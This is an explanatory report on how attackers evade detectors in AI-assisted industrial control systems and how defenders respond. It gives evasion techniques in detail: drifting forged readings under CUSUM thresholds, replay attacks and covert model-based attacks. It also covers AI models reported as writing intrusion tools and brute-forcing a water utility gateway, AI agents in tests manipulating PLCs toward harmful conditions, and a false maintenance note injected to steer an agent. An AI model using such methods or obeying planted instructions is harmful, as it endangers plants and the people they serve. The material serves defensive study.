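# How Attackers Evade Detection in AI-Driven Industrial Systems, and How Monitoring, Forensics and Continuous Testing Respond

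## Industrial systems run with AI, and where their detectors sit

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a water works or the turbines in a power station. An attacker who gets into such a system can change what the equipment does, and often has reason to hide the change until the damage is done. Plants therefore run detectors, which are rules, statistical tests or models that raise an alarm on suspicious data. Some detectors now use learned models, and AI has begun to help run the industrial process itself, so an attacker can try to mislead either one.

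In 2026, the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, polled nearly 700 practitioners. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 34% of their organisations had at least one incident in the past year, up from 22% the year before. Only 13% claimed full visibility of their office and plant networks at every step of an attack.

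### From the sensor to the business network

The smallest working unit of a plant is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as a water level, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the target value, and computes a command. An actuator (a valve, pump, motor or breaker) carries out the command, the process responds, and the sensor measures again. One cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute.

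In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors according to a stored program. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) treats that program as a function from sensor readings to actuator commands, sometimes with several modes that each use a different formula. Engineers load and update the program from a workstation, so anyone who controls the workstation can rewrite the logic. Outsiders can rarely read it. Several state-owned operators told the researchers that regulations classify their PLC code as confidential and bar them from sharing it, even with the security firms they hire. Those firms have to assess the controller from its inputs and outputs.

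The machines that people use sit above the controllers. The operator display shows the state of the process and lets staff adjust setpoints. The historian is a database that records the plant's measurements and commands over time. The engineering workstation holds the programming software. A supervisory system collects data from many controllers, and a link to the business network lets planners see production. Engineers usually draw the whole system as a stack called the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to the enterprise network at levels 4 and 5.

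An operator in the control room seldom sees the water directly. The readings on the display pass through a sensor, a controller and a network, and an intruder at any of those points may be able to alter them. NIST lists false information sent to operators among the incidents a plant should expect, whether the aim is to disguise an unauthorised change or to provoke a wrong response.

### Where AI enters, and how far governments want it to go

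*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* sorts uses of AI in these systems by Purdue level. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies. At higher levels, predictive models look for early signs of equipment failure, estimate maintenance needs from historian data and recommend actions to operators. Language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, on data exported from the plant. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show which ones plants actually run.

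Prediction and anomaly detection are the best-established uses of AI in industrial systems. Muncaster reported that in the SANS survey, a third of organisations were deploying AI or automation tools to make up for staff shortages, and real-time threat and anomaly detection was the most common investment, at 42%. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reported that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for multiple security functions. Nozomi sells OT security products and co-sponsored that survey, which makes the low second figure the more believable of the two.

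AI assistants for operators and engineers came to market more recently. In September 2026 ControlRooms launched agents that look for anomalies across thousands of plant instruments and help staff troubleshoot. In November Siemens extended an engineering agent to one of its main control systems for chemical, pharmaceutical, and oil and gas plants. The agent explains and checks the system's control logic and builds new control modules. Rockwell's factory in Singapore already combines older machine learning with agentic systems, according to IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026).

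AI also controls some industrial processes directly, though the clearest case involves no language model. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions score best, were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement. Other work is still research. *little m* (Li, 2026) presents an agent that turns plant descriptions into mathematical models for process control. Li tested it on 50 scenarios, which assessed how well it formulated the models but did not include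 running a plant with them.

In their voluntary joint principles, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. They also say that data should flow out to the AI without a standing connection back into the plant network, and that every process that uses AI needs a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

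### One tank, one controller, one agent

A simple water tank can show where attacks encounter detectors. Its floor area is one square metre, so each litre raises the level by one millimetre. A sensor reports the level every second, and meters report inflow and outflow. A PLC holds the level near a setpoint of 600 mm by adjusting the inlet valve. The operator display raises an alarm below 300 mm or above 800 mm, and the historian stores everything. At 900 mm, a float switch with its own wire to the valve shuts the inlet, whatever the PLC commands.

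Suppose an AI agent now chooses the setpoint. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. Each morning it reads the previous day's levels and flows from the historian, reads the maintenance notes that technicians have typed, and picks a level to suit the expected demand. Each tool call is a request to software outside the model, such as a request to fetch readings, open a note or change the setpoint to 650 mm. The PLC accepts only setpoints between 500 and 700 mm. An agent trace records the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results.

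This agent has more freedom than the assistants that Siemens and ControlRooms announced. A plant that followed the joint principles closely would probably have an operator confirm each change, and would certainly give the agent no access to the float switch. The permitted band limits what a misled agent can do, but the agent can still do some harm within it. A tank kept at 500 mm instead of 700 mm holds 200 litres less, which leaves a smaller reserve if the supply fails.

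### Four kinds of detector on the tank

Network rules check which machine sends a message, which device receives it, and what command it carries. On the tank, one rule might allow only the engineering workstation to load a program into the PLC, and another might allow only the operator display and the agent's account to write a setpoint. Such rules need few resources to run, and their alarms are easy to understand. They do not detect an attack that causes an authorized machine to send a permitted command.

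A process-physics check compares the readings with what water can do. The tank obeys a simple balance:

predicted level = previous level + (inflow − outflow) × elapsed time ÷ floor area

The residual is the measured value minus the predicted one. If a tank's level starts at 600 mm and inflow exceeds outflow by half a litre per second, the level should rise 30 mm in a minute, to 630 mm. If the sensor still reports 600 mm, the residual is −30 mm, and the check raises an alarm if the residual's magnitude exceeds a threshold. Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to the controller. They recover the PLC's formula from its recorded inputs and outputs, then look for commands that depart from it. Their method assumes that sensor readings are genuine, so it can detect a rewritten program but is not meant to detect a forged level reading. The balance equation can detect the forged reading, provided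 that the flow meter readings are genuine.

Learned anomaly detectors need no equation. Developers train a model on recordings of normal operation, and it scores new data by how far they depart from the learned pattern. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains that this approach suits industry because normal process data are repetitive and correlated, while labelled attacks are scarce. On the tank, a learned model might detect that the valve, the flow and the level no longer move together as they used to, even though nobody wrote a rule about it. Zhou and colleagues compare learned models with rules built from a specification. The rules show why an alarm was raised, but they require expert labour or access to PLC code. Learned models require neither, but their alarms come without a reason, so the operator has to work out what went wrong.

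The last kind of detector monitors the agent. Suppose someone plants a false maintenance note, and the agent lowers the setpoint from 600 to 500 mm because of it. The command comes from an authorised account and carries a permitted value. The water level then changes as physics predicts, and 500 mm appears many times in the learned model's training data. Only the agent trace connects the change with the note. A monitor can search that trace for instructions hidden in what the agent read, or for a setpoint change that the sensor readings do not support. This depends on good records, so CISA advises plants to log the inputs and outputs of AI components under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.

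### True alarms, false alarms and delay

Detection rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that mark real attacks. Raising the alarm threshold usually improves precision but lowers the detection rate. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a learned detector for industrial data, sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data, so about one validation window in a hundred exceeds it. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how rare real attacks are, and CISA asks operators to weigh false positives against this base rate. False alarms distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns.

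Researchers calculate detection rates in different ways. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes and the detector flags 30 seconds of it. Counted second by second, the detection rate is 5%. Under a common convention called point adjustment, flagging any moment of an attack counts as detecting all of it, so the rate is 100%. *PhaseNet++* does not use point adjustment. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* notes that detector rankings can change substantially with the choice of metric and test procedure. Scores from different studies are therefore rarely enough to show which detector is better.

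Neither rate measures detection delay, the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm. In the tank, the water keeps rising during that delay. With a surplus of half a litre per second, it climbs from 600 mm to the float switch in ten minutes. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reported from the SANS survey that industrial defenders caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years. Dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38% of incidents, more than any other method. Those incidents include ransomware and stolen credentials, so the figures do not measure how fast a physics check reacts, but they suggest that many intruders are inside for at least a day before anyone notices.

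Attackers can defeat a detector during an attack or before it. In evasion, the attacker shapes the attack so that a working detector raises no alarm, for example by shifting the reported level so slowly that every residual stays below the threshold. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts beforehand the data that a detector or an agent learns from or remembers, so that the harmful pattern already looks normal when the attack begins. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to suit, so a detector that does well against a fixed list of attacks may do much worse against this kind of attacker. AI may make adapting easier, and an August 2026 advisory has already warned operators of AI-driven attacks on Siemens PLCs.

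### The SWaT testbed

Much of the published evidence on these detectors comes from one small plant in Singapore, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT). It belongs to iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and produces five gallons (about 19 litres) of filtered water a minute. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes six stages, in which the plant takes in raw water, doses it with chemicals, passes it through fine membranes, removes chlorine with ultraviolet light, purifies the water by reverse osmosis and stores the result. Each stage has its own PLC. The PLCs connect to the sensors and actuators over one network and to the supervisory system over another.

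In December 2015 the team ran the plant continuously for eleven days, seven of them normal and four with attacks. The data historian recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second, producing 946,722 samples. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, 26 of them on a single sensor or actuator, while iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41. Researchers usually train a detector on the normal days and test it on the attack days.

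Two of the attacks resemble the tank example. In one, the team switched off the pump that empties the raw water tank and held the reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes to try to make the tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle. In the other, a forged reading of 1,100 mm made a different tank look too full, so the PLC kept pumping water out while the real level fell below its low mark. If it had continued, the attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

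The recording has quirks that affect any result based on it. Attacks are far more frequent than in a working plant. *DKD-KAN* (2026) reports 54,621 attack samples and 395,298 normal ones, so attacks make up 12.14% of a count that evidently covers only the attack period. The normal data also includes unusual behaviour. In one version, the raw water level changes during the first half hour with no recorded flow in or out, because staff were draining the tank. A balance check would have correctly detected the mismatch and raised an alarm, although no attack had caused it. iTrust later released a copy without that stretch. The plant's behaviour also shifts between the training and test periods, and a detector can mistake such a shift for an attack. *CANDI* (2026) addresses this problem in SWaT and other benchmarks.

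iTrust has published later recordings, among them a 2019 set with malware on the engineering workstation and 105 attack-free hours from December 2023, but the 2015 data remain the most studied. The team designed those attacks in advance and assumed that each would get through, so the data contain no opponent who watches the detector and adjusts. Nor do they contain an AI agent. SWaT can test network rules, physics checks and learned detectors, but evidence on agent monitors has to come from elsewhere.

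## Attackers who imitate legitimate tools, and how AI helps them adapt

The SWaT attacks relied on the assumption that every forged reading or command would reach its target. A real intruder first has to get onto the plant's network, find the controllers and learn what they do, and defenders may notice the intrusion at any point. Masquerading, which means making malicious software or activity look like a legitimate tool or user, makes detection less likely.

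### Why a disguised command is hard to recognise

A signature-based detector compares files or network messages with a list of patterns from known attacks. It works well when attackers reuse a malicious program or send malformed messages that no legitimate tool would send.

An intruder may evade detection by imitating a monitoring tool. Suppose the owner of a water tank runs a program that reads the water level from the PLC every ten seconds and shows it on a maintenance dashboard. An intruder's script can send the same request in the same protocol. The two requests may be identical byte for byte, and the PLC responds to both. If the script later changes the setpoint to 650 mm, that message has the same form as one from the operator display. The messages differ in who sent them and why, but they contain little evidence of either.

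The script's file is only slightly more useful for detection. If the script uses the same free communications library as legitimate software, a signature for the library flags both. A signature for the script itself works only until the attacker rewrites the script, which a language model can do very quickly.

Network rules do better, because they raise an alarm when a machine without permission writes a setpoint. They still fail if the intruder works from an authorised machine, and they may not cover reading, since a plant can have good reasons to let many machines read values. The physics check and the learned process detector also miss an intruder who only reads, because the water behaves normally, which keeps the residual near zero.

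### The US advisory on Siemens controllers

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A), published by the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA on 19 August 2026, describes attackers who use this method against Siemens controllers in the United States. The attackers use internet scanning services to find PLCs that are exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. They then use scripts, written with AI assistance, that resemble legitimate OT monitoring tools. The scripts rely on a public library and communicate in S7comm, a protocol that Siemens controllers already accept. They can read and write a controller's memory, configuration and program. Some of the devices still have default passwords or almost no authentication, so the attackers need no software flaw to get into them.

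The agencies list the disguise as "masquerading", a technique in the public MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attacker behaviour. They say the attackers have read from and written to data blocks, the areas of memory where a PLC keeps process values and settings. The targets include five Siemens controller families, one of which has variants built for safety functions. The most affected sectors are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

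The agencies assess that the activity is "likely" persistent reconnaissance, meant to develop capabilities and prepare for later disruption. They believe the attackers are testing their tools against particular PLC models and studying the plants they can see so that later write commands will have an effect. The advisory does not name victims, give the number of affected plants, describe any physical damage or explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts.

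The agencies do not attribute the activity to anyone. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, also describes a separate July warning about Iran-affiliated hackers targeting PLCs from several manufacturers, including Siemens. Two weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had also reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian actors. The overlap in targets may point to Iranian involvement, but it does not identify who wrote the disguised scripts. Greig also quotes Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial systems. Proctor calls the reconnaissance "the first half of an effects operation" and expects the second half to take little effort. The results below suggest that it is often harder than he expects.

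The advisory's detection advice mostly concerns behaviour, such as a write command outside a planned maintenance period. It doesn't list malicious file fingerprints or attacker addresses. This approach makes sense against an attacker who sends valid messages and changes tools often.

### An AI-assisted intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey

According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos, which sells OT security monitoring, to help with the part that concerned a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

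The attacker, who had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the plant and the office systems. It identified the server as a route to industrial equipment and rated it a valuable target, although nobody had given it any background on OT. It then researched the product and ran many automated password guesses against the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT environment.

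AI's clearest effect was to speed up tool development. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for use inside the network, and kept revising it as parts failed. Recovered files show that another program, for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a production-grade one within two days. Both programs drew on publicly known techniques. Dragos estimates that AI cut tool development from days or weeks to hours, though there was no comparable attacker working without AI to check this against.

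Claude supplied the knowledge of industrial systems that this attacker lacked. It added little stealth, at least at the OT gateway, because mass password guessing produces a burst of failed logins that even a simple rule can detect. Dragos says that current models provide no novel capabilities specific to industrial systems, and that it has not observed AI autonomously disrupting infrastructure. This conclusion is easier to believe because a security vendor would have gained more from an alarming one. Dragos recommends adding detection inside the OT network, which it sells, but the advice is reasonable for a plant where one password separated the office network from the gateway.

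### How quickly AI agents reach the control network

Laboratory tests can measure what AI does without relying on the files one attacker left behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built two simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, all working autonomously. On the industrial network, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third step, but they were the first models to complete any steps reliably. The averages measure progress through a fixed scenario, so they do not show how the models would fare against a security team that responded.

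Models improved faster on the company network. With the same computing budget per run, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run completed 22 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about six hours. Raising the computing budget tenfold improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator.

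Those results were soon out of date. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. AISI had given the range stronger security controls and had not planted a route through it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so users of the public versions should expect more refusals. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates an enterprise network, not a power plant (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The result is therefore little evidence of whether the models could control a turbine, but it suggests that current models would get through the office network, where many attacks on plants begin, far more often than the February models did.

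A test by the consultancy Booz Allen gives a much higher estimate of what AI can do in an industrial setting. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated OT laboratory. Starting from a compromised machine at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment and adapted when something blocked them.

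The contrast with AISI's average of 1.4 steps out of seven probably has several causes. Booz Allen tested in October, with newer models, and the two laboratories set different tasks. Booz Allen's headline results also do not show how much its staff helped or whether anyone was defending the network. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it sells OT security assessments. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes an earlier report on AI attackers, released alongside a new security product. Booz Allen said then that its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in testing.

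Even so, an attack that took ten times as long as Booz Allen's 16-minute one would still reach the controllers in under three hours. Defenders in the SANS survey caught fewer than half of incidents within a day.

### From access to physical damage

An attacker who reaches a controller still has to make it do harm, and *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this second step separately. The researchers connected four real PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heated process, a mixing and evaporation process, and a set of four linked tanks. An AI agent had network access to the PLC and received a description of the process, a harmful goal and some readings of how the process responded. It did not know which protocol the PLC used, what its memory locations meant or how its program worked. For the single tank, the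 goal was to keep the level above 85% for 30 seconds.

Five models each attempted every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run allowed up to 100 actions and an hour of interaction, and no person helped the agent. The processes had some automatic protections, such as a trip that forced cooling when the temperature rose above 135°C. No security team or intrusion detector tried to stop the agent. The researchers leave testing defences to future work.

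| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the controller accepted | 141 |
| Wrote to a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

GPT 5.5 fully succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, out of 75 full successes across all five models. It succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, but in all three attempts with only nine of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash was next, with 15 successes in 48 runs, and the other three models had between five and nine each. GPT 5.5 is now several versions old, so these rates are more likely to be too low than too high for the strongest current models.

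The agents sent ordinary reads and writes in each controller's own protocol, as do the disguised scripts in the US advisory. On the Siemens S7-300 controller, which belongs to a family listed in the advisory, the agents obtained valid data in all 60 runs, and GPT 5.5 achieved the harmful goal in all 12 of its attempts. On the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers, the agents obtained valid data in only 12 of 60 runs each. *PLCBench* used one device for each protocol, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the protocol from that of the device, its configuration or the available client software.

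These failures leave traces that defenders can use. On the Beckhoff controller, 48 runs found the service but never read any data, and 40 of those kept going until they had used all 100 actions. A network monitor would have had a long series of odd or failed requests to examine. The successful GPT 5.5 runs left less to examine, since half of them reached the goal within about 38 actions.

Another 62 runs wrote to a relevant value but failed to hold the harmful condition, either because the control program counteracted the change or because the agent had to control several variables at once. With four linked tanks, for instance, it had to raise one above 85% while keeping another between 45% and 60%. More feedback from the process appeared to help. Among runs that made a relevant write, 64.0% reached the goal with more feedback, against 44.2% with less. The quiet reading that the US agencies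 observed could therefore help attackers prepare, even if it changes nothing at the time.

### Adapting an attack to a different device

Some attacks do need a software flaw, and a method that works on one controller often fails on another. Researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack that let them run their own code on one model of WAGO PLC. The new version worked on a different model, but the last stage of development alone took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model usage fees.

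The researchers had to redirect the model when it got stuck, correct it when it followed false leads, and give it technical information about the device. Jones (2026) notes in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that they worked in a test environment with no active defender to avoid. When they tried to extend the result into a tool for lasting remote control, they permanently disabled the PLC. An attacker who did this in a plant would lose the target and probably alert the operators.

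Forescout sells security for such devices, but it reported the failure and the amount of human help, neither of which makes the threat look larger. Even experts using AI needed about a working day for the final stage alone. Forescout does not report how long the same experts would have needed without AI, so the test cannot show how much time AI saved. It also provides little evidence that a novice could have done the job.

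*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) does compare AI with people, though on a different kind of task. The researchers entered an AI agent in a 48-hour contest that Dragos ran in October 2025, against more than 1,000 teams. The agent briefly took first place after seven hours and finished sixth, with 32 of 34 challenges solved, although the researchers stopped it after 24 hours. It reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. It used every hint on offer, and people fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave it minor guidance. Most of the challenges involved analysing malware, logs and recorded industrial network traffic, so the agent did not have to attack a live plant or get past anyone defending one. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent. Their result shows that AI can interpret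 industrial data quickly, which is as useful to defenders as it is to attackers.

### New capabilities or familiar attacks at greater speed

The US agencies call AI-generated scripts an "evolution in threat actor capabilities". They say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to build working tools, and lets attackers adapt to defensive measures. In a November blog post quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported more AI-assisted attacks since September, and found them faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people without AI tools. But it also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

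The two accounts largely agree on weaknesses. The advisory also describes known vulnerabilities, weak passwords and controllers that should never have been reachable from the internet. The accounts differ more on stealth. The NCSC says the AI attack frameworks now in use are noisy and therefore easy to detect, whereas the US agencies describe scripts built to look harmless.

Both accounts can be right because they describe different activity. The NCSC described incidents in many sectors where attackers used frameworks that search exhaustively for any way in. The US advisory concerns attackers who study particular controllers and may want to remain unnoticed for months. An attacker could do both in a single intrusion, searching the office network noisily and then reading quietly inside the plant.

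The NCSC's account implies that existing detection rules are still useful. Scans, repeated login failures and sudden bursts of requests should trigger alarms, and the main difficulty is responding before the attacker moves on. But these rules may miss attackers like those in the US advisory. To detect them, defenders need to know which machines normally communicate with each PLC, what those machines read, and whether anyone approved a change. That requires records of normal work, which many plants may not have.

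NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is more urgent in tone than the November post. It appeared on 1 December, the same day as AISI's results. The two posts are consistent, because the November one described attacks that had already happened, while the December one concerns what new models can do. Real attackers may take some time to match the laboratory results, especially where they rely on cheaper models.

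On 5 December the FBI also warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau named neither the attackers nor their victims. It did not single out industrial controllers, so the warning is weak evidence about attacks on plant equipment. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that the AI tools automate the work from reconnaissance to data theft, but people still choose the targets and supervise.

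Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool that attackers began to misuse within weeks of its release in July. In *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the bureau published 102 network addresses and a set of ARTEX fingerprints, and that it wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically. Fingerprints are useful when attackers run a common tool unchanged, but less so against a script that a model has written for one target. The NCSC has already named five frameworks besides ARTEX and warns that future ones may be stealthier.

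Automatic containment could shorten the response, but it carries a risk in a plant that is absent in an office. If a false alarm cuts the operator display off from the tank's PLC, the operator can no longer monitor a process that is still running.

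## False readings that stay within normal physical bounds

An attacker who can write to a controller can overfill a tank, but the level sensor will show the rising water and an operator will probably act. Attackers who want more time therefore forge the readings too. Engineers can predict how levels, pressures and temperatures change, so a crude forgery is easy to detect. A forgery is much harder to detect if it follows those predictions and moves gradually away from the true values.

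### Two tests on the residual

The tank's balance equation is a model built from physical laws. Engineers can also estimate a model from recorded commands and measurements, which is called system identification. With either model, a test determines whether the residual, the gap between the reported and predicted values, warrants an alarm.

The simple threshold test checks each sample separately, so with a threshold of 5 mm, a residual of 4 mm can recur every second for an hour without setting off the alarm.

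The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, also responds to small residuals that persist:

S_k = max(0, S_{k-1} + |r_k| − b)

Here r_k is the residual at sample k, S_k is a running score that starts at zero, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. When S_k exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets S_k to zero. Engineers set b slightly above the average size of a normal residual so the score keeps falling back towards zero when nothing is wrong.

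Suppose that, for the tank, b is 2 mm, the threshold is 20 mm, and there is one sample per second. A residual of 4 mm per sample raises the score by 2 mm each time, so the score reaches 20 mm on the tenth sample and sets off the alarm when it exceeds the threshold on the eleventh. A residual of 1.5 mm never sets off the alarm because it is smaller than b, so the score stays at zero.

### How a small bias empties the tank

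Those 1.5 mm errors can add up if each prediction starts from the last reported level, because that level already includes the earlier errors. After 600 samples, or ten minutes, the reported level can be 900 mm away from the real one.

An attacker could empty the tank in 400 seconds by adding another 1.5 mm to the reported level every second, provided customers draw at least 1.5 litres per second. The PLC would reduce the inflow to hold the reported level at 600 mm, so the real level would fall by 1.5 mm per second while the display still showed 600 mm. The low-level alarm at 300 mm would not sound because it uses the same false reading. Trying to overfill the tank by subtracting 1.5 mm every second instead would fail after 200 seconds, because the water would reach the float switch at 900 mm, which does not depend on the forged reading.

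An attacker who knows the test's settings can distort the reading faster. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) derives the attacker's best strategy against a cumulative-sum test, which is to use up the whole threshold at once and then add exactly the allowance at each step. On the tank, that means 22 mm in the first second and 2 mm in each later one, or 1,220 mm in ten minutes. An attacker who forges sensor readings can calculate the prediction and choose false values to match, but one who manipulates a valve or pump has to guess how the process will respond and is therefore more likely to be detected.

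Applying the balance equation to total inflow and outflow over a longer period can expose the drift. While the attacker drains the tank, the flow meters record 1.5 litres per second more leaving than entering. After one minute the level should have fallen by 90 mm, but the reported level has not changed. After 400 seconds the difference between the expected and reported levels is 600 mm.

Flow-meter error limits how small a discrepancy this check can detect. Suppose about five litres per second pass through the tank and each meter can be wrong by 1%. If one meter reads high and the other reads low, the calculated balance is wrong by 0.1 litres per second, or 6 mm of level per minute. That adds up to 60 mm in ten minutes, so a ten-minute check needs a threshold above 60 mm. It would easily detect a gap of 900 mm, but not an attacker who shifts the level by only 0.1 mm per second. That attacker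 needs 50 minutes to hide a change of 300 mm, compared with 200 seconds at the faster rate, which may give a technician time to look into the tank. Like the second-by-second check, this one needs genuine flow readings.

### Replayed readings and Stuxnet

An attacker can produce convincing readings without understanding the process. In a replay attack, the attacker records measurements during normal operation and sends them again later, while the equipment does something else. The recorded values have realistic noise and are consistent with one another because they are real measurements. The start of the replay is the riskiest moment for the attacker. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) points out that a jump between the last live value and the first replayed one may set off an alarm.

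Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyses its earliest known version, which attacked the valves that control gas flow through the centrifuges. The malware waited for the process to settle, which could take about 30 days, and recorded 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs and outputs, one second apart. It then closed valves to raise the gas pressure, potentially to five times the normal level, and replayed the snapshots to conceal the change.

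*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reports that the 21 seconds of readings ran in a loop that supplied both the control-room screens and the software alarms. The plant's control program kept running on the false inputs, but its commands no longer had any effect. It is still unclear whether this version caused damage.

Stuxnet's later version, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, suspended the normal control program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. The rotors normally spin at a constant speed, so a frozen value looked right. Langner shows that many accounts mistakenly attribute the replay to this version. Freezing a value takes little work but suits only quantities that rarely change. A water level that stayed exactly the same for ten minutes while customers drew water would look suspicious.

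Both disguises had weaknesses that a defender could have used. A 21-second loop repeats its noise exactly, unlike a real sensor, so a search for repeated sequences could have exposed it. A longer recording would make that search harder. During the speed attack, a group of 164 centrifuges slowed from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then sped up again. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection.

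### Covert attacks that use a model of the plant

In a covert attack, the attacker changes the commands and uses a model of the plant to remove their effects from the readings. Suppose the attacker lets an extra 200 litres into the tank and hides the additional flow. The model predicts that the level will rise by 200 mm, so the attacker subtracts 200 mm from the reported level. If the model is perfect, the reported level is what it would have been without the attack, and the residual is unaffected. Urbina and colleagues accept that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can drive a process into an unsafe state while the readings agree with the physics.

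An imperfect model leaves a trace. Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, describe its size with a simple formula, which assumes no noise:

trace left in the readings = (1 − α) × true effect of the attack

The factor α compares the attacker's model with the real plant, and equals 1 when the two match. If α is 0.95, the attacker removes only 190 mm of the 200 mm rise from the reported level, leaving 10 mm. Spread over 200 seconds, that is 0.05 mm per second, far too little for the cumulative-sum test in the tank example to detect. Detecting a slow covert attack therefore requires examining the signal's behavior over a longer period.

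PASAD (Process-Aware Stealthy Attack Detection) is a learned detector of this kind. It reduces each stretch of consecutive readings from one sensor to a point in a mathematical space that captures the signal's main patterns. Normal stretches form a cluster there, and PASAD raises an alarm when a new point lies too far from the cluster's centre. Because it handles each sensor separately, it does not check whether the level agrees with the flow.

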